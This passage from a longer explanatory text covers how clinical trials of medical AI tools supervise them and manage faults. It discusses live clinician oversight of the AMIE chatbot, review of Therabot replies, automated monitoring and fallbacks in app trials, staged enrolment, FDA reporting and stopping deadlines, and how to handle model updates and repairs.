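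When a fault depends on a particular kind of occasion, such as an update to the hospital's record system, the number of occasions matters more than the number of patients. If a trial has been through one update without trouble, n is 1 for the risk that an update breaks the alert. The shortcut 3/n does not work for such a small number, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper limit of 95%. After ten updates without trouble, the limit is still 26%. A trial team can learn more about this risk by rehearsing updates on a test system than by enrolling more patients.

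Shared faults also affect the other methods. If one outage adds 30 failures of a single known type to the earlier list of 40, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 20% (8/40) to 11% (8/70), although nobody has learned more about the remaining types. Counting the outage as one failure avoids this. In a sequential test of severe errors, one fault could push the count over the boundary in a morning. The calculated error rate would be misleading, but it would still be right to pause the trial because the next patient is likely to be affected by the same fault.

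Faults that begin suddenly are often easier to find than scattered errors, since the failures share a date, a site or a software version. Totals for each arm hide this pattern, so the closed report should list when and where each serious event and performance error occurred. If every patient has received the same bad advice since the first day, there is no sudden change to notice, and the fault can be found only by comparison with the control arm or by someone who reads the advice and recognises that it is wrong.

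## Supervising each use and exposing patients in stages

A fault that affects every patient can do most of its damage between two committee meetings. The trial of GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics enrolled about 113 patients a day, roughly half of them in the AI arm. If its monitoring committee had met monthly and the tool had begun giving dangerous advice the day after a meeting, about 1,700 patients would have entered the AI arm before the next one. An artificial pancreas can do harm much faster. Many of these devices adjust the insulin dose every five minutes, or about 26,000 times between quarterly meetings, and an overdose can leave a patient unconscious within hours.

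More frequent meetings would help only a little, because staff still need time to collect the data and prepare a report. A person or program can catch a fast fault only by monitoring the system when it happens. A clinician can recognise a plausible but wrong reply, and software can detect within seconds that data have stopped arriving. Both will miss some faults, so a trial can also limit harm by enrolling a few patients first and admitting more only after someone has reviewed what happened to them.

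### A doctor watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually thorough live supervision of AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. The study had no control arm. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor or nurse practitioner who would see the patient.

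Seven of the hospital's doctors acted as safety supervisors, clinicians who watch individual uses of an AI system and can interrupt them. The patient shared their screen over a video call, and the supervisor followed the chat with camera and microphone off. Supervisors had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- they had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
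- the chat was causing the patient significant emotional distress
- they saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation
- the patient asked to end the session.

The third criterion lets a supervisor act on a danger that nobody listed in advance. When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected AMIE's errors. An error the supervisor noticed could therefore mislead the patient only until the chat ended.

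The study also excluded patients with a known pregnancy because of the IRB's restrictions, and those with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for such complaints. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the participants needed emergency care. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer.

Of the 114 patients who began the study session, 14 did not complete it. Seven had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, and system failures stopped another five. The last two raised concerns that should have excluded them, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. In both cases, the recorded reason for the visit was not what the patient really wanted to discuss. A hospital that relies on such records to keep certain patients away from a chatbot should expect a few to reach it anyway.

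No supervisor stopped a chat under the four criteria, but supervisors added something on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) instead reports corrections or additions in as many as six chats.

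### What no stops in 100 conversations can show

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, so by the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of stops is about 3%. If 10,000 similar patients used AMIE under the same conditions, there could still be 300 chats that a supervisor would stop. After 50 chats, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Each model was therefore used in only 50 chats, which raises the upper limit for each to about 6%.

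These limits also assume that supervisors notice every chat that meets the criteria. If they noticed only 60% of them, the 3% limit would rise to 5%. Independent doctors later graded the transcripts and found few weaknesses, mostly gaps in the medical or family history. Their findings are reassuring about AMIE, but the grading did not directly test the supervisors. A better test would have supervisors watch simulated chats without telling them which ones contain planted errors. It could also show whether their attention fades. The supervisors in Boston watched an average of only about 16 chats each, and someone who has watched several hundred harmless ones may be slower to spot a dangerous one.

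The study provides much less evidence about AMIE without a supervisor. Patients who know that a doctor is watching may behave differently. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe. No participant needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency and send the patient to hospital.

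The appointment was a further safeguard. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses left out the final diagnosis in 10 of 98 cases. That is a modest problem when the patient sees a clinician within five days, but a patient using AMIE alone might decide not to see one. The appointment was still an imperfect check on the chatbot, because clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand.

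The three additions by supervisors are therefore better evidence about unsupervised use than the absence of stops. Two of them concerned possible emergencies, and without a supervisor neither patient would have had that conversation before the appointment. The rate of 3 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that conversational AI "can be safe" for most urgent care complaints. Their evidence supports this when a doctor watches the chat and an appointment follows, but not when the chatbot is used alone.

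### Reading the messages afterwards

A 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, enrolled the kind of patients that the AMIE study turned away. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder could use Therabot on their phones, while a control group of 104 could not. The app prompted them to use it for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. They could write at any hour, and some of the busiest times were in the middle of the night, so watching every conversation live would have required staff around the clock for eight weeks.

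Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after the app had sent them and contacted participants to correct any inappropriate ones, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. When the app detected suicidal thoughts or similar dangers, it showed a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line.

Staff intervened 28 times. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that 15 interventions were for safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Only the 13 corrections were clearly chatbot errors, since people with depression may have suicidal thoughts whatever software they use.

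Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. The 13 corrections amount to one for every 2,000 messages, or about 12 for every 100 people with access. The team had felt confident enough to start the trial because more than 90% of replies in tests of earlier versions met good therapeutic practice. If even 1% of replies in the trial had fallen short of that standard, about 260 would have been poor, 20 times the number of corrections. Either the chatbot had improved greatly or staff corrected only the replies that seemed likely to do harm. The number of corrections depends on the reviewers' threshold as well as on the chatbot, so a protocol should define what calls for a correction.

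The delay before somebody reads a message matters just as much, especially when a participant writes about suicide at three in the morning. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that the team had to be ready to intervene "possibly right away". A protocol can set a maximum delay. Brodeur and colleagues mention that a physician has to rate each reply from Alan Health's chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes.

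Many studies supervise far less closely. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, lists several chatbots with human oversight but found that most other studies reported no human monitoring during use. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff looked for alarming replies two or three times a week, so a harmful message could go uncorrected for days. *Safety and User Experience*, a trial of a version of the Woebot app that used generative AI, reports that a review of the generated text after the trial found no failures of the automatic safeguards. That result is useful for planning later trials, but the review came too late to protect the participants.

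### Automatic checks and fallbacks

People cannot watch every calculation, and someone reading the conversations may not notice that the software is using yesterday's data. This is especially a problem for an adaptive system, which can learn from faulty data and carry the fault into later decisions. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that such failures can spread quickly and silently if nobody monitors the algorithm itself.

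*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method and its use in two trials of health apps. In both, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant an encouraging prompt, and it updated its rules during the trial based on participants' responses. Oralytics used data from a toothbrush with sensors to encourage 79 dental patients in Los Angeles to brush their teeth well. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25.

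The method begins before the trial, when the developers list what could go wrong and give each problem a colour. A red problem, such as sending someone far too many prompts, harms participants' experience or makes the data less useful, and needs immediate repair. A yellow problem, such as being unable to obtain current data, prevents the algorithm from learning or choosing properly. A green problem is one that staff still have to document so that the final analysis can allow for it. The software tests for the listed problems and emails the team when it finds one. The team then looks for the cause, fixes the problem and records how many participants and decisions it affected.

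An email protects people only after somebody reads it, so the developers also write fallbacks, procedures that take over automatically when something fails. Each morning, Oralytics prepared a backup schedule of prompts for all of a participant's remaining days and stored it on their phone. If the phone lost contact with the central software, the app followed the latest stored schedule. If the system could not build a schedule properly, it gave each possible prompt a 50% chance of being sent. If incoming data were faulty, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

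MiWaves had no backup schedule. When its algorithm failed to make a decision, the central software sent a prompt with 50% probability. When an update failed, the algorithm kept its previous rules.

Both trials needed these fallbacks. The table lists the main incidents. Some details come from an earlier version of the paper, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024).

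| Trial | What went wrong | Immediate effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed twice | Phones used their stored schedules | The team restarted it, and it was working again the next day |
| Oralytics | The algorithm lost contact with its database three times | Participants received schedules that were not personalised | The team restarted the database but had not found the cause by 2024 |
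| Oralytics | The central software did not wait for all the schedules to arrive | Some participants received blank schedules | The team fixed it on the next business day |
| MiWaves | Staff removed fraudulent participants, but the algorithm still counted them as active | Some participants received decisions meant for others | The team fixed it within a day |
| MiWaves | The cloud computer ran low on memory twice | The algorithm and its database crashed | The team added memory and a warning, which later went off once |
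| MiWaves | The software skipped check-ins that participants missed while travelling across time zones | The algorithm had no data for those decisions | It left them out of its learning, and the team postponed a full repair |

The fallbacks worked best when the software plainly stopped. They did not prevent the blank schedules or the mix-up between participants, because the algorithm was still producing valid decisions in both cases. Intervention staff discovered the blank schedules by noticing that very few participants had prompts scheduled. A monitoring system should therefore check what reaches the patient as well as whether the algorithm is running.

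The mix-up also shows how hard it is to rate severity in advance. Trella and colleagues class it as yellow, although they list failing to recognise that someone has left a trial among the possible causes of red problems. The difference between yellow and red hardly matters for an app that sends encouraging messages, but if an insulin algorithm gave one patient another's dose, the error could kill within a day, and the device would have to stop using the algorithm at once.

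Fallbacks should also match the stakes. Software that sends toothbrushing reminders can fall back on a coin toss, since neither result is dangerous and the data remain useful. An insulin pump would need something like a conservative dose set by the patient's doctor, and an alarm. If a sepsis alert fails, the software should notify the ward and nurses should return to their usual checks. Otherwise, they may assume that no alert means the patients are well.

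### Automatic checks on what a chatbot writes

The checks in Oralytics and MiWaves were mainly for technical faults. A chatbot can pass all of them while confidently giving dangerous advice. Trella and colleagues acknowledge that language models will need further safeguards because their output varies.

A second model can screen each reply before the patient sees it. In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, a study with university students, researchers wrote more than 200 examples of inappropriate replies and used them to choose the instructions for a screening model based on GPT-3.5. A screening model works at night and, unlike a person who reads the replies afterwards, can block them.

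The screening model will also miss some dangerous replies. Suppose it blocks 90% of them, and a human reviewer working alone would catch 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 2% of dangerous replies would get past both. The share is likely to be higher, because a reply plausible enough to get past the model may also get past the reviewer. The team can estimate the combined miss rate by testing both on the same set of dangerous replies, as long as none were used to develop the model.

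The same test helps to interpret an alarm that never goes off. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a small study of a therapy chatbot for students, therapists could monitor the conversations and receive alerts about harmful content, but no alert occurred. The chatbot may have behaved well, or the alarm may not have worked. Planting a few harmful replies before the study and checking that the alarm detects them would help to show which explanation is more likely.

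### Widening enrolment step by step

The AMIE study included a simple form of staged enrolment. Earlier studies had tested AMIE on actors, and the team refined the clinic version with simulated patients. The team then enrolled ten real patients and paused recruitment, as the protocol required, while the hospital's study staff read the transcripts and other data to check that the supervision worked. The study continued with the protocol unchanged and went on to complete 100 chats.

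Ten patients are enough to reveal a confusing procedure or a broken video link, but too few to estimate the chatbot's error rate with much precision. Even if none of the ten receives a dangerous reply, the true rate of such replies could still be about 26%. The AMIE team sensibly used its pause to check the supervision rather than to declare the chatbot safe.

Neither the AMIE team nor the Therabot team reduced supervision as good results came in. The table shows how a trial of a chatbot for heart failure patients could do so. The group sizes and conditions are a proposal, not an established standard. The last column lists similar practices from existing trials.

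| Stage | Supervision | Condition for moving on | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial on 300 messages | Patients see only the nurse's replies | No dangerous drafts, and all fallbacks work in a rehearsed failure | Silent trials are common |
| First 10 patients | A clinician watches live and corrects errors afterwards | Independent readers find no danger that the supervisor missed | AMIE's pilot and pause |
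| Next 90 patients | The same | No dangerous replies, and the chatbot handles urgent symptoms correctly | AMIE kept live supervision for all 100 patients |
| Next 300 patients | Staff read every reply within 15 minutes, and the chatbot is closed at night | No more dangerous replies than the protocol allows, and no serious harm during the delay | Staff read Therabot's replies after sending, and physicians rate Mo's within 15 minutes |
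| Wider enrolment | Automatic checks, plus clinicians reading a random sample | Regular reviews continue until the trial ends | The Korean trial of a coaching app plans to audit 10% of sessions |

The size of each group should depend on the rates of dangerous replies that results from earlier groups have ruled out. After ten patients without a dangerous reply, the rate could still be as high as 26%, which would mean about 23 dangerous replies among the next 90 patients if each had one conversation. Enrolling those patients without live supervision would be reckless. After 100 patients without a dangerous reply, the upper limit falls to 3%, or about nine dangerous replies among the next 300 patients. Whether nine is acceptable depends on how many of them staff could correct before anyone acted on the advice.

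The conditions for moving to the next stage should be based on all the chatbot's errors, including those a supervisor corrects. If the trial counted only injuries, a skilful supervisor could make a dangerous chatbot look ready. The trial also needs a separate condition for how the chatbot handles urgent symptoms, tested with actors if necessary, because 100 routine conversations might include no emergencies.

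Each review must come late enough for harm to appear, but waiting for 30-day readmissions at every stage could add several months to a trial. A reasonable compromise is to wait long enough to detect fast, severe harms before enrolling the next group, and to keep following earlier patients for slower ones. Some stages should also last through a weekend and a software update, since a group enrolled over a few quiet weekdays may not encounter the conditions in which the system fails.

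The AMIE team reviewed the first ten patients itself, which is understandable in a small study. In a larger trial, a DMC or an independent clinician should decide whether to widen enrolment.

### Does supervision change what the trial tests?

An AI intervention includes how people use the system, so having a supervisor changes the intervention. In the AMIE study, every patient who finished a chat then spoke to a doctor before filling in the survey about AMIE, so some of their satisfaction may have been with the doctor. The need for a computer and screen sharing probably also affected who took part. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. A sponsor that removed the supervisor after such a study would be giving an untested intervention to a different group of people.

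The chatbot or its users may behave differently under supervision, so results from supervised use should not be treated as evidence about unsupervised use. This is still a weak reason to begin without supervision, because investigators can withdraw it in stages and check at each one whether behaviour changes. For a fair comparison, independent readers should grade a random sample of conversations from every stage without knowing how closely each was supervised. Investigators must also record whether patients followed the advice, because patients may trust it more when they know that a doctor is watching.

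However, a trial with few patients at each level of supervision cannot reliably detect small changes in safety. If 3% of patients received an unsafe reply under live supervision, the trial would need about 750 patients at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. With 100 patients at each level, it could detect little except a drastic worsening in the chatbot's replies. Being watched will also still have some effect on patients, since those who consent to a trial normally know that researchers may read what they write.

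Comparing one stage with the next can also mislead if something else changes at the same time. The AMIE team changed its model after 50 chats. If it had also ended live supervision then, nobody could have separated the effects of the two changes. Once earlier stages had shown that lighter supervision was reasonably safe, randomising patients between the two levels over the same period would avoid this problem. The main comparison with the control arm should then include only patients enrolled under the supervision intended for ordinary care, and their controls from the same period. Patients from earlier stages would still count in the safety analysis.

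Supervision doesn't always have to be withdrawn. If a hospital intends a nurse to read every conversation for as long as it uses the chatbot, the nurse is part of the intervention, and a stage without one would add risk without answering a useful question. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's researchers call live oversight one way to maximise safety and say they have also explored delayed review by doctors in simulations. As Brodeur and colleagues describe that arrangement, AMIE only collects the patient's history and gives its diagnoses and plan to a doctor. Such a product would need a trial with the doctor in that role, while a trial of one that advises patients directly would have to show that it is safe once the supervisor is removed.

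## From a warning sign to a pause, a repair and a restart

Suppose the heart failure chatbot passes its early stages and enters a larger trial at eight hospitals. It is a significant-risk device, and FDA has approved the trial. The chatbot answers questions and is meant to pass messages about urgent symptoms to a nurse. So far it has missed about one urgent message in 50. The sponsor then installs an updated version at one hospital. Over the next two weeks, 12 patients there write about symptoms that need same-day attention, and the chatbot passes on only nine of the messages. One of the other three patients writes that she can now sleep only sitting up, a sign of fluid on the lungs, and the chatbot suggests extra pillows. She and another patient later need emergency admission. The third comes to no harm because her daughter calls the nurse.

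If the update had changed nothing, the chance of three or more misses in 12 would be about 1 in 650. Across eight hospitals, at least one would have such a cluster by chance in about one fortnight in 80. This is more than enough reason to act before anyone knows the cause, though it does not prove the update is at fault.

### Who can stop the AI, and how much to stop

The cardiologist who runs the trial at that hospital can act first, because US rules let an investigator depart from the protocol in an emergency to protect a patient's life or physical well-being. The sponsor can pause the trial at any or all of the hospitals, with or without a recommendation from the DMC. An IRB can suspend its approval if the research is associated with unexpected serious harm. FDA can withdraw its own approval, but it must first offer the sponsor a hearing unless continuing the trial would pose an unreasonable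 risk to public health.

These people can choose between several responses, which protect different patients.

| Response | Whom it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Halt enrolment | Future participants | Enrolled patients keep using the faulty version |
| Switch the chatbot off | Everyone who is using it | Patients lose a service they may rely on |
| Return to the old version | Everyone who has the new one | Any fault that the update repaired comes back |
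| Exclude a group | That group | Somebody has to know who is at risk |
| Have a nurse read every message | Everyone, if the nurse is quick enough | It changes the intervention and needs more staff |
| End the trial | Everyone in the trial | The research question stays open, and other hospitals may go on using the product |

In this example, the sponsor should switch off the chatbot at the affected hospital that day and cancel the update elsewhere. Halting enrolment first would not protect the patients in danger, because they already have the chatbot. The other seven hospitals still have the old version and can reasonably continue.

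After the chatbot is switched off, patients may still act on advice it has already given. A nurse should read every conversation since the update, even those that look routine, because the suspected fault is a failure to recognise urgent messages. Staff should then ring anyone who may be acting on bad advice, and tell all the patients at that hospital which number to call instead. They should also keep following these patients, since some harm may appear only after the pause. If a participant asks, FDA must give them a copy of any report of adverse effects from the device's use on them.

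*Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* describes a trial in children that suspended its insulin algorithm from March to June 2019 because another study had found an error in the same software. Enrolment stopped, and 50 children in one arm went back to pumps without the automation for ten weeks. After the repair, they restarted their 18-week study period from the beginning. The researchers later used the ten weeks to represent ordinary pump treatment, rather than the planned run-in, when the children had been unusually careful about insulin at meals.

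In March 2020, Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, paused the main trial of its Horizon algorithm, now sold as part of Omnipod 5. A rare fault could make the system use a wrong glucose value. The company had received no reports of harm, and said its engineers found the fault by monitoring trial data in real time. It expected to have new software by the end of April, but MedTech Dive reported that the pause lasted three months. A sponsor should therefore choose a substitute treatment that patients can stay on for much longer than the repair is expected to take. For insulin pumps, the obvious substitute is the same pump with the algorithm switched off. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that the Omnipod pump then delivers doses set in advance by the patient or clinician.

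### When a harm counts as unanticipated

US reporting duties depend largely on whether an event is an unanticipated adverse device effect. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), the government's online text of the device trial rules, defines this term at 21 CFR 812.3(s). The term covers any serious adverse effect on health or safety, life-threatening problem or death caused by or associated with the device, if the investigational plan or application had "not previously identified" the effect "in nature, severity, or degree of incidence". It also covers any other unanticipated serious problem associated with the device that relates to participants' rights, safety or welfare.

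An association between the chatbot and the admissions is enough for an investigator to report them, without proof that the chatbot caused them. But whether to report them also depends on what the sponsor wrote in the plan.

| What the plan lists | Are the two admissions unanticipated? |
|---|---|
| Nothing about missed emergencies | Yes, in nature |
| Delays that slightly worsen symptoms | Yes, in severity |
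| Emergency admission after about one urgent message in 50 | Probably, in degree of incidence |
| Missed emergencies that may lead to admission or death, with no rate | The sponsor can argue that they are not |

A short list of anticipated harms therefore means more reports for the sponsor, because more harms count as unanticipated. This gives the sponsor a fairly good incentive to think about failure modes before the trial. But a sponsor can also avoid reports by listing every conceivable harm in vague terms. An IRB can prevent this by asking for an expected rate beside each serious harm. If the sponsor has no basis for a rate, it should say so in the plan, and the protocol should require a prompt report of every such event.

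### Deadlines for reporting and stopping

Most of the time limits below come from eCFR's *Reports* (21 CFR 812.150). The deadline for stopping is in 812.46(b).

| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator learns of an unanticipated effect | Report it to the sponsor and the IRB | As soon as possible, and within 10 working days |
| The sponsor first receives notice of the effect | Evaluate it immediately and send the results to FDA, all the IRBs and all the investigators | Within 10 working days |
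| The sponsor decides that the effect poses an unreasonable risk | Terminate every trial, or part of a trial, that presents the risk | As soon as possible, within 5 working days of the decision and 15 of the first notice |
| An investigator departs from the plan in an emergency | Tell the sponsor and the IRB | Within 5 working days |
| An IRB withdraws its approval | The investigator tells the sponsor, who tells FDA, the other IRBs and the investigators | Within 5 working days at each step |
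| The sponsor asks investigators to return or repair a device | Tell FDA and the IRBs why | Within 30 working days |

The duties to report unanticipated effects and to stop a trial also apply to devices without significant risk, but not to exempt diagnostic products or software that is not a device. Because the duty to stop covers "parts" of a trial, the sponsor can stop the trial at one hospital or stop testing one version of the software. The duty also extends to the sponsor's other trials if the same software poses the same risk there.

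These time limits are long for software. If an investigator took the full ten working days and the sponsor the full 15, the trial could run for five weeks after a doctor first learned of the harm. At the Kenyan trial's rate of enrolment, nearly 2,000 more patients would enter the AI arm in that time. The words "as soon as possible" should rule out such a delay, but people could disagree about what was possible.

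FDA finalized its latest guidance on these duties, *Investigator Responsibilities*, in December 2025. The guidance is meant to help investigators identify what they must report to sponsors and IRBs in drug and device trials, and FDA confirmed in its official notice that it is not binding. According to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*, FDA kept the ten-working-day limit for devices and expects investigators to review the reports of unanticipated effects that sponsors send them. For drugs, investigators must report serious adverse events immediately, which FDA takes to mean generally within one calendar day.

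AstraZeneca objected to that difference when the guidance was a draft. RAPS quotes the company as calling ten days "unduly long" for an effect that could be fatal. The objection seems right, but FDA could not have shortened the limit in guidance, because the regulation sets it. A protocol can set a shorter limit. For a chatbot that talks to patients at home, one day is reasonable for a suspected missed emergency.

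Article 80 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires sponsors of device trials to report two kinds of events "without delay", as MedDeviceGuide notes. The first is serious adverse events with a reasonably possible causal link to the device, whether or not the plan listed them. The second is device faults that might have led to such an event in less fortunate circumstances, which would include the case of the patient whose daughter rang the nurse. In the United States, the same case would be reportable only if somebody judged it to be an unanticipated serious problem in its own right.

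### Finding out whether the AI caused the harm

The investigation should begin with the logs, which show what each patient wrote, which version replied and what appeared on the screen. If the chatbot flagged a message but the nurse's inbox failed to display it, retraining the model would not fix the problem.

The team can then replay the case by sending the saved message to the new version again. One replay is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the chatbot fails to flag a message 5% of the time, there is still a 36% chance that 20 replays will show no failure. If the team runs the message about sleeping upright 50 times through each version, and the new version misses it 40 times and the old one once, that would be strong evidence against the update. Replay works best for the first reply in a conversation, because a patient who had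 received a different answer might have written something else next.

FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2021) lists the evidence doctors use to judge whether a drug caused an event, including the timing, a plausible mechanism, and whether the reaction stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. Replay resembles that last test but puts nobody at risk, which is one of the few ways that harm from software is easier to investigate than harm from a drug.

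The timing alone could wrongly implicate the update. Feng and colleagues sort the possible causes of a drop in performance into changes in the outcome, the inputs and the relationship between them. In this example, the hospital might have given patients a new leaflet in the same week that led them to describe breathlessness differently. Running both versions on messages from before and after that week would separate the explanations. If both versions miss the newer messages, the wording is probably responsible, but if only the updated version misses them, the update probably is.

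The team also has to ask whether a clinician would have acted differently. Two cardiologists who do not know what happened to the patients could read the messages and decide what a nurse should have done, and by when. If a patient wrote at 2 a.m. and was admitted at 4 a.m., but the nurse's shift began at 8 a.m., the admission would probably have happened even if the chatbot had flagged the message. The miss would still count as a performance error, and it would also show that the trial has no cover at night.

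### Harm that case reviews cannot find

Reviewing cases one by one works poorly for events that are common even without the AI. Suppose 1,000 patients have the chatbot and 1,000 do not, and there are 130 emergency admissions in the first group and 100 in the second. The best estimate is that the chatbot caused 30 of the 130. But if nothing distinguishes those 30, each admission has only a 23% chance of being one of them. A reviewer who asks whether the chatbot probably caused each admission will reasonably answer no all 130 times, and so will miss the estimated 30 that it caused.

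FDA reports that three of the Horizon trial's 240 participants had severe low blood sugar during the three months of automated treatment, and that none of these events was attributed to the algorithm or to a malfunction. The attributions may well be correct. But severe low blood sugar is a familiar danger of insulin treatment, and the trial had no control arm, so nobody could check whether it happened more often than it would have with ordinary pumps over the same period.

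FDA issued separate guidance in December 2025 on how sponsors should analyse such events together, but it covers drugs and biological products, not devices. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*, reports that the guidance revises the recommended analyses to reduce the need for unblinding.

The device definition of an unanticipated effect includes one that occurs at a higher "degree of incidence" than the plan expected, so a raised rate of admissions can qualify even if no single admission is suspicious. The sponsor's deadlines would presumably begin when the DMC reports the excess. A charter for a device trial should state this, because the regulation does not mention monitoring committees in this context.

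### When a repaired model is a new intervention

Once the team knows the cause, the sponsor has to decide whether the repaired chatbot is still the product that the IRB and FDA approved. Changes to the investigational plan normally need FDA's approval first, and the IRB's where appropriate. Under 812.35(a)(3), a sponsor can make some device changes without FDA's prior approval but must notify the agency within five working days. The change must respond to information gathered during the trial, be supported by credible evidence such as test data, and not be a significant change in design or basic principles of operation.

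That test works better for a pump than for a language model, because adding one sentence to a chatbot's instructions can alter thousands of replies without changing the design. A more useful measure is how often the versions before and after the repair would give patients different advice. The team can run both on 1,000 saved messages and compare the results. If the advice changes only for the 12 messages that the repair was meant to affect, it is fair to call the repaired version the same intervention with a fault removed. If it changes for another 60, the sponsor has a new version whose effect on patients is unknown, however small the edit.

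By this measure, replacing the underlying model usually creates a new intervention, while adding memory to a server does not. Changing an alert threshold also creates a new intervention, unless the change was planned in the protocol, because staff will receive a different number of alerts and may respond to them differently.

Data from the old version remain part of the trial. Its harms belong in every safety analysis, because the trial exposed those patients to it. The sponsor has three choices for the main outcome. Keeping everyone in a single analysis estimates the effect of a product that its maker repairs as it goes, which may be what a hospital would buy. Analysing the versions separately estimates the effect of each one, but with fewer patients. If the update came halfway through, the confidence interval for the new version alone would be about 41% wider than planned. Starting again,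 as the trial in children did for the affected participants, gives the clearest answer but takes longest.

The protocol should specify which of these applies, and people who have not seen results by arm should decide any case it does not cover. Otherwise, a sponsor could declare a new version after every bad run and keep only the data from a good one.

### Updates that nobody announced

Many chatbots depend on a model that another company hosts and can change without telling the trial team. The sponsor can first guard against this with a contract that fixes the exact version, requires notice of any change and keeps the old version available until the trial ends, since nobody can replay a case on it otherwise. The sponsor can also avoid the problem by running a downloaded model on its own computers, though the best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones.

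The sponsor can also send the same 100 test messages every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. An update that changes the advice for 5% of messages would have less than a 1% chance of leaving all 100 answers unchanged. The team must first measure how much the answers vary from day to day without an update, or it will get constant false alarms.

If the check reveals a change, the team should treat it like a known update made without the required approvals. The team should switch to the fallback, find the date of the change, and tell the IRB, as well as FDA if it oversees the trial. It should also read a sample of the conversations since that date. It should not wait for evidence of harm, because the IRB approved a different version. Even an update that the vendor calls minor and that improves general benchmark scores can worsen answers about heart failure.

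### What a restart requires

The US rules define termination as a discontinuance before the trial is complete, but they do not define a pause, so it is unclear whether a sponsor who stops for a week to investigate has terminated the trial. It is safer to ask FDA and the IRB at the time.

Under 812.46(c), the sponsor of a significant-risk device such as this chatbot needs both IRB and FDA approval to resume a terminated trial. For other devices, IRB approval is enough, unless the sponsor terminated the trial because of an unanticipated effect that posed an unreasonable risk, in which case FDA must also approve. This gives the sponsor of a lower-risk device a reason to stop early, before it has formally decided that the risk is unreasonable. An early stop is good for patients, but it can also mean that FDA does not review the repair, so the IRB should ask why the sponsor stopped.

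Before approving a restart, the IRB should want evidence that the repair works on more than the three original messages, because any competent developer can make a chatbot handle three known cases. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired version misses fewer than about one urgent message in 50, the team needs to test it on 150 urgent messages that were not used in making the repair and find no misses, by the rule of three. The team should also repeat all the earlier tests, because a chatbot that has become more cautious about breathlessness may now send the nurse so many harmless messages that the urgent ones wait.

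The IRB also needs to know whether the team has established the cause or only suspects it, what the team will tell participants about the fault, and who will watch the first conversations after the restart. Returning to live supervision for a short time makes sense if the repair changed many replies. If the team never found the cause, testing can still support a restart, but only with closer supervision than before, because the fault may return in a form the tests didn't cover.

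### Locking the model or repairing it

A locked system makes a trial far easier to interpret and protects patients from harmful updates like the one in this example. Sponsors who want to keep improving the product reply that a trial can take years, so its result may describe software that nobody would install by then. They also have an ethical argument, because it would be indefensible to knowingly leave patients exposed to a fault to keep the data tidy.

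The ethical argument is decisive for dangerous faults but does not justify continual improvement. A sensible default is to lock the model, allow only repairs that participants' safety requires, and save other improvements for the next trial. Each repair should be as narrow as possible, since a sponsor may be tempted to include unrelated improvements in an urgent fix. Sometimes the team can protect patients without changing the model. For example, sending every message that mentions sleep or breathing straight to a nurse makes patients safer the same day and gives the team time to test a proper repair.

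Sponsors can plan for some changes. Under 812.25(d), the investigational plan must describe "each anticipated change in the device" during the trial. For products on the market, US law has allowed FDA since the end of 2022 to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a developer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. Shanmugam and colleagues reviewed 56 sources on trials and regulation of medical AI and found that managing changes under a predefined plan was a recurring theme.

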